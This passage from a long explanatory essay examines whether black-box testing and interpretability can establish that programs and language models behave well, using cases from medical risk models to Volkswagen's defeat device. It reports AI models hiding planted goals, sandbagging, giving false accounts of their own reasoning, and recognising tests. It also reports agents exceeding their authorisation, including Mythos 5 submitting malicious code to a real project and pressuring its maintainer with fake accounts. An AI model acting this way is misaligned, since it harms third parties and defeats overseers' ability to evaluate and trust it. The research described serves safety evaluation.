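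The ordinary test could not expose this fault because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care. A program therefore scored better if it had learned the rule, and more records of the same kind would only have made the rule look better supported. Researchers also could not ethically send patients with asthma home to see how many died.

The team assumed that the network had learned the asthma rule too. They knew ways to correct that, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they worried about similar rules that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma rule, but the researchers could see its weight for asthma and change it.

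Caruana and colleagues later found more such rules when they trained a new kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. The model adds up separate contributions from individual facts about a patient and from ten pairs of facts, and a doctor can view each contribution as a graph. It scored 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 for logistic regression on the same records. The graphs showed the asthma rule again, and also that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care.

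None of the readable rules from the 1990s was about chest pain. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, AAAS's summary of a later talk by Caruana, he and his colleagues believe the old network had learned about chest pain without anyone realising. If so, a team that had corrected only the asthma rule would have put a dangerous program into use.

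Inspection revealed these faults, but a tester could have found the asthma rule in the network without looking inside. She could have entered the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the predicted risks. The records contained 46 facts about each patient, so she could have tried changing each one in turn. Testing combinations would have been harder, because there are 1,035 pairs of facts and 15,180 groups of three. Like anyone reading the graphs, she would also have needed enough medical knowledge to see that a lower predicted risk for patients with asthma was suspicious.

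Readable models become harder to read as they grow. In the same paper, Caruana and colleagues trained one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 facts about each. They examined its predictions for three patients instead of trying to go through the whole model.

Whether the asthma rule is a fault depends on who uses the model. Caruana (2022) pointed out that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally receive, and patients with asthma do die less often with that care. A doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it.

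### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could learn the street map of Manhattan from directions alone. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes between them, and wrote each route as a series of compass directions. They trained networks of the type used in language models to predict the next direction. One learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from routes that wandered at random.

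All three networks did very well on ordinary tests. Nearly every turn they gave was legal, meaning a street ran in that direction, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

But giving legal turns can be easy. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time because the columns are hardly ever full.

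For a harder test, they introduced detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's direction with another legal one chosen at random, and the network had to find its way from there. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

| Network trained on | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
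| Shortest routes with imitation traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Random errors did not seem to explain this, because when the researchers added them to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were very far from having learned the real map.

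That conclusion was partly wrong. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the network trained on random routes and found a distinct pattern of activity for each intersection. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could tell from the activity, at least 90% of the time, that the taxi was there. They could also work out which intersection came next for 89% of the legal turns they tested.

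To check that the network used these patterns, researchers changed its activity mid-route to the pattern for a different intersection next to the taxi's destination. In 200 trials, the network gave the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time. When they used the patterns of random intersections instead, it gave that turn only 8% of the time.

So this network did have a good map, but it sometimes lost track of where the taxi was. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and when the one for the current intersection is weak, another can become stronger. The network may then give a turn that is legal at that other intersection instead of the current one. The pattern became especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of the training data, but 5.4% of positions on the routes Beckmann and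 colleagues generated to repeat the map-drawing test. Repeated detours also lead to such positions. These errors are not random, which may be why Vafa and colleagues' random errors produced a much better map.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in a severe detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their diagnosis, though more than a quarter of the detour routes still failed.

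For the other two networks, inspection supported the original verdict. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of the intersections with the same accuracy, and the networks failed almost every severe detour test. An inspection in 2024 had been misleading. Vafa and colleagues had used a simple method to read the taxi's position from the same kinds of network, and it was right in more than 90% of examples. The results may differ partly because Beckmann and colleagues scored each intersection separately, so good results at busy intersections could not make up for poor results elsewhere.

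The detour test showed that none of these networks would be a reliable guide to Manhattan, but it could not show an engineer what to repair. Someone who trusted the tangled map might have tried to teach the random-route network streets it already represented. Beckmann and colleagues instead suggest training it on more long rides that are still far from their destinations.

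## What can be learned by looking inside a neural network?

Beckmann and colleagues could diagnose the taxi network because they worked out how its activity represented each intersection, then changed that activity to check. Researchers study language models in much the same way. A language model splits text into words or parts of words and passes them through dozens of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each one, and these numbers are the model's activity. Anyone who has the model's weights can record or alter this activity, but working out what it means is hard.

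### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have seen the question in training and stored the answer. The output would be the same either way.

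The simplest tool for investigating this is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activity. A researcher could collect sentences about many American cities, record the activity at one layer, and train a probe to separate the Texan cities from the rest. If the probe also works on cities left out of its training, it has not just memorised a list, and the activity probably contains information about which state a city is in.

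Decoding information from a model's activity doesn't show that the model uses it. A model could represent the fact that Dallas is in Texas and still answer from a stored link between "Dallas" and "Austin". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, says that a probe alone can only identify what someone could decode from the activity. To find out whether the model relies on the information, someone has to change it.

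A probe also detects only what the researcher thought to look for. To find concepts without choosing them beforehand, researchers look for features, which are units or directions in the network's activity that stand for a concept. Lindsey and colleagues did not use single neurons as features because they took the usual view that most neurons respond to several unrelated things. They trained a second network to imitate part of the model with 30 million artificial units, few of them active at any moment, and labelled units by reading the texts that activated them.

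For the Dallas sentence, they found groups of units for Dallas, Texas, capitals and saying "Austin", and traced which groups strengthened which others. One path ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together led to "Austin". There was also a shortcut that didn't go through "Texas". But they traced these paths in the imitation, which reproduces the original model imperfectly, so the paths were only a hypothesis about the model itself.

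To test it, they intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas units, the activity for Texas fell, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the units for "capital", the activity for Texas hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas units with the California units from the same sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it had only stored an answer for Dallas.

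An intervention like this shows that the Texas step affects the answer, but it does not fully explain how the model answers. Barez and colleagues warn against treating the two as equivalent. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried with the method, and the examples they published were the successes. Even for a prompt of a few dozen words, a person needed several hours to understand how the model processed it.

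### Adding 36 and 59

Inspection has also shown that a model's account of its own method can be wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how the same model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and found two routes running in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit exactly. If the estimate is in the low or middle nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

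When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. According to Anthropic, the model learned from texts written by people how to describe arithmetic, but had to find its own way of doing it.

Other researchers have found different unfamiliar methods of addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral, and that this representation strongly affects their answers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes a part of a model that breaks a sum into several smaller ones. For 6 + 8, it separately works out the remainders when the total is divided by 2, 5, 10 and so on. Researchers have not unified these accounts, but none of them resembles the school method of carrying the 1.

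This matters for Moor's second kind of evidence, the justifications a program gives for its decisions. The schoolbook steps are a good reason to believe that 36 + 59 is 95, and anyone can check them. They do what Moor wanted from the professor's reasons for a grade. But they are poor evidence of how the model will handle the next sum, because the model didn't use them to add. Someone who believed the explanation would expect mistakes like forgetting to carry, and would look for the model's errors in the wrong places.

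In another case, the model's justification was bad as well as untrue. When the model was asked for the cosine of a large number, its output sometimes described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and produced made-up steps that led there. The missing calculation is weaker evidence of a false explanation than the made-up steps are, because the researchers' tools capture only a fraction of what the model computes.

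Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether a model can learn to report its own workings better than an outsider can, and found no sign that it has special access to the causes of what it does. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Earlier experiments had given mixed results.

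### What an explanation is worth

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much a program's justifications help someone predict its decisions. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to answer yes or no to questions such as whether to buy a particular car. Each question listed ten facts, and each copy followed a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. A third of the copies learned to give the true reason for their answers, a third learned to give no reason, and a third learned to confidently give a false reason, citing facts that had nothing to do with the rule.

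A separate language model then received ten of a copy's decisions and predicted 90 others. In some trials it also received the copy's explanations, or the output of one tool for reading the copy's internals. The table shows how often its predictions were correct.

| Seen besides the ten decisions | Copies with no explanations | Copies with true explanations | Copies with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
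| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Whatever reasons the copy gave when pressed | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| The best internal tool | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

True explanations improved predictions more than any internal tool did, and false ones made predictions slightly less accurate. In practice, though, a user doesn't know whether an explanation is true. Predictions made with the best internal tool were about equally accurate whether the copy was honest or not.

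That tool estimates how much each fact in the question contributes to the answer. Most of the other tools, including features like those described above, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools' readings mostly reflected which facts were in the question, and hardly reflected whether the decision depended on them. A probe for Texas has the same weakness.

### Looking for something that someone planted

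In a blind audit, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model tended not to reveal this goal. Four teams searched for it. The three that had the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

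Anthropic's researchers did find features related to pleasing reward models. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much inspecting the model's internals helped them, though it is often taken as a success for inspection. Four teams are also too few to support a success rate.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the comparison on a larger scale by using a language model as the investigator instead of human teams. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end, and succeeded if any of them was right.

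With ordinary conversation alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target model. A helper model wrote the openings of many different texts, and the target continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The next two best tools also worked from outside. One made the target write the user's side of a conversation (53.2%), and the other supplied the first words of the target's answer (51.6%).

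The five internal tools raised the success rate, on average, from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training not to confess. On the models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by between three and four percentage points.

Individual cases show why results varied so much. One model was biased against the regulation of AI. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation, but in 8 when it could see features, because some of them concerned regulation and prompted it to ask about the subject. Two of the outside tools led to 15 discoveries each. Another model had learned to cheat on programming tests. Its features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator didn't think to ask about cheating. When researchers altered a model's activity to make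 it more honest, it often confessed to faults it didn't have, and this tool cut the success rate to 22.3%.

Avoiding false accusations is just as important in a real audit, and the UK AI Security Institute tested whether auditors could do it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with five models, two of which had learned to underperform on some tests. The other three did not underperform, but had odd behaviours meant to mislead the auditors. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, having wrongly accused all three of these and missed one of the two that underperformed. With another 80 hours, and permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly, the same number they would have got right by accusing all five.

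Probes for deception did better than reading the models' answers, and correctly flagged one of the deceptive models on many tests. But they also gave false alarms, for example on a model that was not deceptive but used too many double negatives. The auditors had trouble knowing how far to trust the probes.

These results depend heavily on how someone plants the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that the more readily a model's replies mention its planted bias, the more often an auditor finds the bias by conversation alone (a correlation of 0.79). *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that the training method also strongly affects how easy the model is to interpret. So a high success rate may be due more to an easily audited model than to a good tool.

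### Behaviour that nobody planted

Faults in real models are usually unintended, and Karvonen and colleagues looked for faults of this kind. In one case, they gave Google's Gemma 3 a script containing a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named "max" and "min". Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts.

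When the researchers renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", which doesn't affect what the code does, Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. It had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic. The researchers found this cause without looking inside the model.

They automated the procedure and collected thousands of such cases. Then they asked a strong language model to predict, from a transcript, whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also consult one of three tools that read a model's activity, but none of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same when models from two other companies made the predictions, and after a night of automated attempts to improve how the predictor used the tools.

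The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. The researchers suggest that a planted behaviour is easier to spot because it shows up as a concept that doesn't fit the context. For instance, a model trained to keep a secret word may have that word active during a conversation about something else. In Gemma's case, the names "max" and "min" were plainly visible, and only their effect was hidden.

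Supporters of interpretability often say that its tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming or ruling them out. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In each case, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The sample is small, but it suggests that researchers should credit a tool only for leads that nobody would have thought of without it.

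The correct answers in their main test came from changing the prompt, so the researchers excluded tools that intervene in the model. Using such tools would have amounted to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. The researchers also point out that anyone who can run the model could make the change and see what happens. This is an important limit, because inspection would be most valuable where no such experiment is possible, and in those cases nobody can check whether inspection works.

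### Is the signal already in plain sight?

Even an accurate probe may be unnecessary. In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli (2026) proposes checking first whether the model's output already contains the information the probe is meant to add, and then whether a simple program could get it from the input. Everything a model's activity reveals about a prompt depends on that prompt, so the probe is useful in practice only if the model has done useful work in extracting the information. Erramilli also checks whether the signal remains when nobody has asked the model for a verdict, and whether it leads to better decisions under realistic conditions.

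In one test of permissions, an assistant receives requests such as deleting a file, and half of them are for files the user isn't allowed to access. A controller can block a tenth of the requests and send another tenth for review. Missing a forbidden deletion counts as a worse error than missing a forbidden read.

A probe on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, separated permitted from forbidden requests perfectly. Yet it led to slightly worse decisions than a rule based only on what the user wanted to do, regardless of permissions. Blocks and reviews were limited, and with the probe they went to minor violations as readily as to serious ones. The average loss was 3.33 with the probe, 3.18 with the rule and 5.01 when everything was allowed.

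Multiplying the probe's score by the seriousness of the action reduced the cost to 2.16. Replacing the probe's score with the model's own output, measured by how strongly it favoured "block" over "allow", reduced the cost to 1.744, close to the lowest possible cost of 1.740. Anyone with access to that output therefore didn't need the probe. Erramilli added this comparison after seeing the first results, so it was not an independent confirmation, but it is hard to see how a probe could have done much better.

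The probes did better in a test with hidden backdoors, which are deliberate flaws that an attacker can trigger. The monitor ranked short programs by how suspicious they were, and an auditor then examined the top 2%. In each simulated batch below, about 15 programs, or 1%, contained a backdoor. The table gives the average number that went undetected.

| What the monitor used | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
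|---|---|---|---|
| Activity while the model read the code | 2.65 | 4.95 | 6.60 |
| Activity when also asked for a verdict | 3.94 | 2.18 | 1.98 |
| The model's output scores, with training | 9.15 | 4.42 | 5.12 |
| The text of the program, with training | 9.05 | 9.05 | 9.05 |
| A direct question to the model | 11.85 | 14.93 | 12.22 |

For all three models, the best monitor used internal activity. Reading that activity worked best before anyone asked for a verdict in Qwen2.5-7B, but afterwards in the other two. On a newer model from the same family, the best method for Qwen2.5 would have missed more than three times as many backdoors as the newer model's own best method. Probes that used published sets of features did much worse than the best probe on the raw activity in the two models where Erramilli tried this comparison in advance, though one set came from a slightly different version of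 the model.

Whether a probe adds anything to the model's output therefore depends on the task. It did for backdoors, but not for permissions. The backdoor result still calls for caution, because the probes learned from 500 pairs of programs with and without backdoors, and no one has such examples for a fault that nobody has thought of. The attackers also did not know that anyone was reading the model's activity, so they did not try to get around it.

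### How far can anyone rely on inspection?

The most hopeful view is that inspection could eventually provide something close to a guarantee. People have tricked models into giving dangerous information, and each trick can currently be discovered only by trying it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that looking inside models might make it possible to block all such tricks systematically.

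Barez and colleagues argue more modestly that performance alone can't settle whether a model is safe, because the model may rely on a fragile shortcut, may have seen the questions before, or may recognise that it is being tested. This is a strong argument that tests miss something, but it doesn't yet show that inspection can reveal what they miss. The researchers acknowledge this in their review, describing the assumption that understanding models makes them safer as largely untested.

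Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that he expected no current line of research, including his own, to produce highly reliable ways of checking the safety of systems far more capable than people. He thought people saw interpretability as the only real solution because they judged other methods by a stricter standard. He still wanted researchers to pursue it as one of several layers of defence.

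Later that year, Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had given up trying to fully understand models and would instead work on methods it could test on concrete tasks with existing models. He has also told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he has become a convert to probes, which he calls simple and boring but effective.

The audits and prediction tests fit Nanda's view better than the hopeful one. Barez and colleagues could rightly reply that these experiments used the inspection tools available now, and studied behaviour that people could also have found by testing. But a tool that can't explain why Gemma misread a short function deserves little trust as the only evidence about a hidden motive.

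Lindsey and colleagues built their 30 million artificial units because they thought single neurons were too muddled to interpret. If that turns out to be wrong, the tools may improve, because inspectors could study the model itself instead of an imperfect imitation of it, which would remove one source of error. But finding a neuron that responded only to Texas would still show no more than a probe does. To show that the model uses the neuron to answer "Austin", inspectors would have to change the neuron's activity and see the model stop giving that answer.

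## What if the program can tell that it is being tested?

Most faults occur whether or not the program is being tested. The date-counting program miscounts a lease that ends in 2126 whether the request comes from a tester or a property company. But the engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars checked whether the car might be undergoing an emissions test and, if so, changed how the engine ran.

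### Volkswagen's engine software

Regulators tested new cars on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. A driver followed a published speed profile, so every manufacturer faced the same test. One American profile lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Publishing the profile makes the test fair, but it also means manufacturers know exactly what the test involves.

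In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that they had used portable equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted about 5 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although both had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted cheating.

Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, explained the mechanism after analysing the firmware, the software stored in the engine's controller. Bosch had written it, and Volkswagen set its parameters. A variable with the misleading name "acoustic condition" recorded whether a test might be under way:

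1. When the engine started, the software set the variable to "test" if the temperatures and air pressure were within wide limits, as they nearly always were.
2. It then compared the time and distance travelled with up to seven stored profiles, several of which closely matched official tests.
3. Once the car had strayed outside every profile, the software ruled out a test and switched the engine to its road settings.

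The software therefore treated every drive as a test until there was evidence that it wasn't. If this was a mistake, the car only kept its emissions low for longer than necessary.

Volkswagen had a reason not to run the cars clean all the time. Sending exhaust gas back through the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out a filter. According to New York's attorney general, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, but the rules required it to last 120,000.

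Contag and his colleagues wrote a program to search for the same mechanism elsewhere, and it found potential cases in 406 of 926 firmware files. They also found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X, which cut back one of the car's cleaning processes 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, when the standard European test of about 20 minutes would already be over.

The road measurements were also black-box tests, but they exposed the problem because they were made under the conditions in which the cars are used. Inspection then showed what caused the problem and which other cars had it.

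### The step that breaks

Someone who trusts the laboratory results reasons like this:

1. The program passed n tests without a failure.
2. Its failure rate on demands like those tests is therefore probably below 3/n.
3. The tests are a fair sample of the demands it will meet in use.
4. Its failure rate in use is therefore probably below 3/n.

For Volkswagen's software, the first two steps hold but the third is false. More laboratory tests only strengthen the second step. After 3,000 clean tests, a regulator could be confident that the cars would fail fewer than one in a thousand laboratory tests, but would still know nothing about how often they fail on the road.

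A Bayesian observer also can't use repeated laboratory tests to distinguish a car that is clean everywhere from one that is clean only in tests. Suppose she thinks a car that passes is nine times as likely to be the first kind as the second. Both kinds pass every laboratory test, so each pass multiplies her odds by one, and after 10,000 passes they are still nine to one. A single measurement on the road could change them enormously.

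Testers can usually correct a wrong mix of demands by drawing their tests from real use, but this is harder when a program responds to signs of the test itself. Regulators could have defeated the stored profiles by recording real journeys and replaying them on the rollers. But according to *How They Did It*, some Volkswagen firmware from December 2014 also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which doesn't need to be turned when a car is on rollers.

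A program can respond to such a sign without having any concept of a test. In the early 1990s, General Motors made some Cadillacs burn a richer mixture of fuel when the air conditioning was on, to stop the engine stalling. This raised their carbon monoxide emissions above the limit, but official tests at the time took place with the air conditioning off.

### What finite tests cannot separate

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal version of the problem for language models. Alignment here means behaving as the developers intend in every situation, tested or not. The paper describes a model by the probability π(a | h, z) that it takes action a, given the conversation so far, h, and any cue, z, that is more common in tests than in use, or less common. The theorem has three assumptions:

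- The tests cover only a finite set of conversations.
- The possible models include some that can act differently depending on the cue.
- At least two of the possible models act identically throughout the tests but differently elsewhere.

By the theorem, no test of this kind can tell those two models apart. The probability of a test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the model's actions, averaged over the cues that occur in tests. The two models have the same value of π for every tested conversation and cue, so both produce each transcript with the same probability. Any method of scoring the transcripts will therefore do no better than guessing.

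The first assumption is true of all real testing, and the second is mild, since Volkswagen's software met it with ordinary code. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third, because tests can't distinguish two models that differ only where nobody tests. This is true even without the cue. Someone who tests only years before 2100, for example, can't distinguish a correct calendar program from one that gets 2100 wrong.

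The theorem also doesn't show how likely the badly behaved model is. Moor could reply, as he could to Block's lookup table, that a merely possible alternative doesn't defeat an inductive inference. That reply is weaker here, because nobody could build Block's table, whereas Volkswagen spent years selling cars that could detect a test. How much the theorem should worry us depends on whether training tends to produce models that treat tests differently, which is an empirical question. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result and accepts that testing remains informative.

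A second result in the paper is more useful to a tester:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference, across all behaviours, between a behaviour's probability in tests and its probability in use. I measures how much information the model's input contains about whether it is being tested or used. If tests and use are equally common, I ranges from 0, when the input contains no such information, to about 0.69, when the input always shows which it is. When I is 0, the model must behave the same way in both, so test results carry over to use.

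A small leak allows a much larger difference in behaviour. To guarantee that no behaviour is more than one percentage point more common in use than in testing, the leak I must be at most 0.00005. To limit the difference to one in a million, which could matter if the behaviour is catastrophic, I must be at most 5 × 10⁻¹³. It is hard to see how anyone could measure a leak that small in a language model.

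Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava and a bridge. The bridge always had guardrails in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent avoided the lava whether or not there were guardrails, while another took a risky shortcut when it detected few of them. Across 100,000 runs in the test conditions, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%.

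He also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its instructions indicated a test and another when they indicated real use. It was right every time on new questions when the instructions kept their original wording. With reworded instructions it was right in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, mostly because it gave no valid label. When it did give one, it chose "test" 959 times out of 960. The model had evidently learned to respond to particular words, and a tester who rephrased the instructions would soon have noticed something odd. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a switch, though he trained this one in deliberately.

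### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model with this ability may act differently when tested. In *‘I think you’re testing me’*, Nolan (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and sometimes objected to them openly.

Researchers can look for such remarks in a model's answers or written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also ask the model directly, or train a probe on its internal activity. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) compares asking with probing on 11 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model had to classify 400 items, half from tests and half from real use. The table shows five of the models, with their size in billions of weights. A probe score of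 0.75 means that the probe rates a test item as more test-like than an item from real use 75% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5 in either column.

| Model | Probe score | Share correct when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 0.508 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.507 |

In most of the models, the probe separated tests from real use better than the model's answers did. A tester who only asked the 3-billion-weight Qwen model would have concluded that it could not tell them apart. The gap is partly an artefact, because Manek reported each model's best layer, chosen after seeing the results, which inflates the probe's score, and because the smallest Llama model gave usable answers to only 60% of the questions. As with the Texas probe, the models may not use the information the probe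 detects. Larger models were not consistently more aware of being tested. The largest had 32 billion weights, so these results may not hold for the most advanced models.

Developers now publish warnings alongside those models' test scores. In September 2026, OpenAI described a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what the user authorised. It based the test on an incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, exceeded its authorisation in 48% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

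OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model, cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider such a result together with the findings on evaluation awareness. The fall from 48% to zero is too large to be luck in a test of any reasonable size. Either better behaviour or better recognition of this kind of test would explain it equally well.

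### An attack on a real project

Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed.

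In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model attacked because it believed everything around it was part of the exercise. In simulated versions of the original exercise, they gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm. The model often wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid arguments for this. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

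The researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall. Also, whenever the model argued badly about whether a target was real, it concluded that the target was not.

If the model had attacked because it believed the scene was simulated, strong evidence against that belief should have reduced the attacks. The model may have dismissed the evidence, but its answers to the direct question suggest otherwise. More likely, its remarks about simulation were at least partly excuses, much as a related model's account of carrying the 1 did not describe how that model added. If so, written reasoning is an unreliable measure of evaluation awareness, even when it explicitly mentions a test.

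Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that the scene isn't real. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any bad result by saying the model knew it was a test.

Good results are also open to doubt, because a program may behave well only when it recognises a test. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13% (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

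### Eleven tests of about three abilities

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of what it will do. In a 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind tried to avoid the question of what the model will do. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that a model must be very good at acting covertly and understand its own situation to do severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities and so could not do severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims.

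*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review of the argument that took about four person-months. DeepMind had used eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine of them essentially checked whether the model noticed that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the eleven. Treating all eleven as independent would exaggerate the evidence, just as it would to count ten inputs repeated a hundred times as a thousand separate tests. The reviewers thought only two of the five tests of covert ability gave the argument meaningful support.

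They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did not reliably show the behaviours tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. For example, the tests covered single sessions, and a model with a memory might learn about its situation gradually.

The reviewers also objected that the argument was circular. A model that understood its situation could recognise a test of that understanding and fail on purpose, so failure shows inability only if we assume that the model lacks the ability being tested. DeepMind had acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out.

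In practice, testing may still reveal an ability that a model learns to hide. To hide it from the start, the model would have to become good at hiding it before any test caught it. Developers who test each new version have some chance of seeing the ability while the model is still bad at concealing it. This is a reason to test early and often, though it becomes less reassuring as the improvements between versions get larger.

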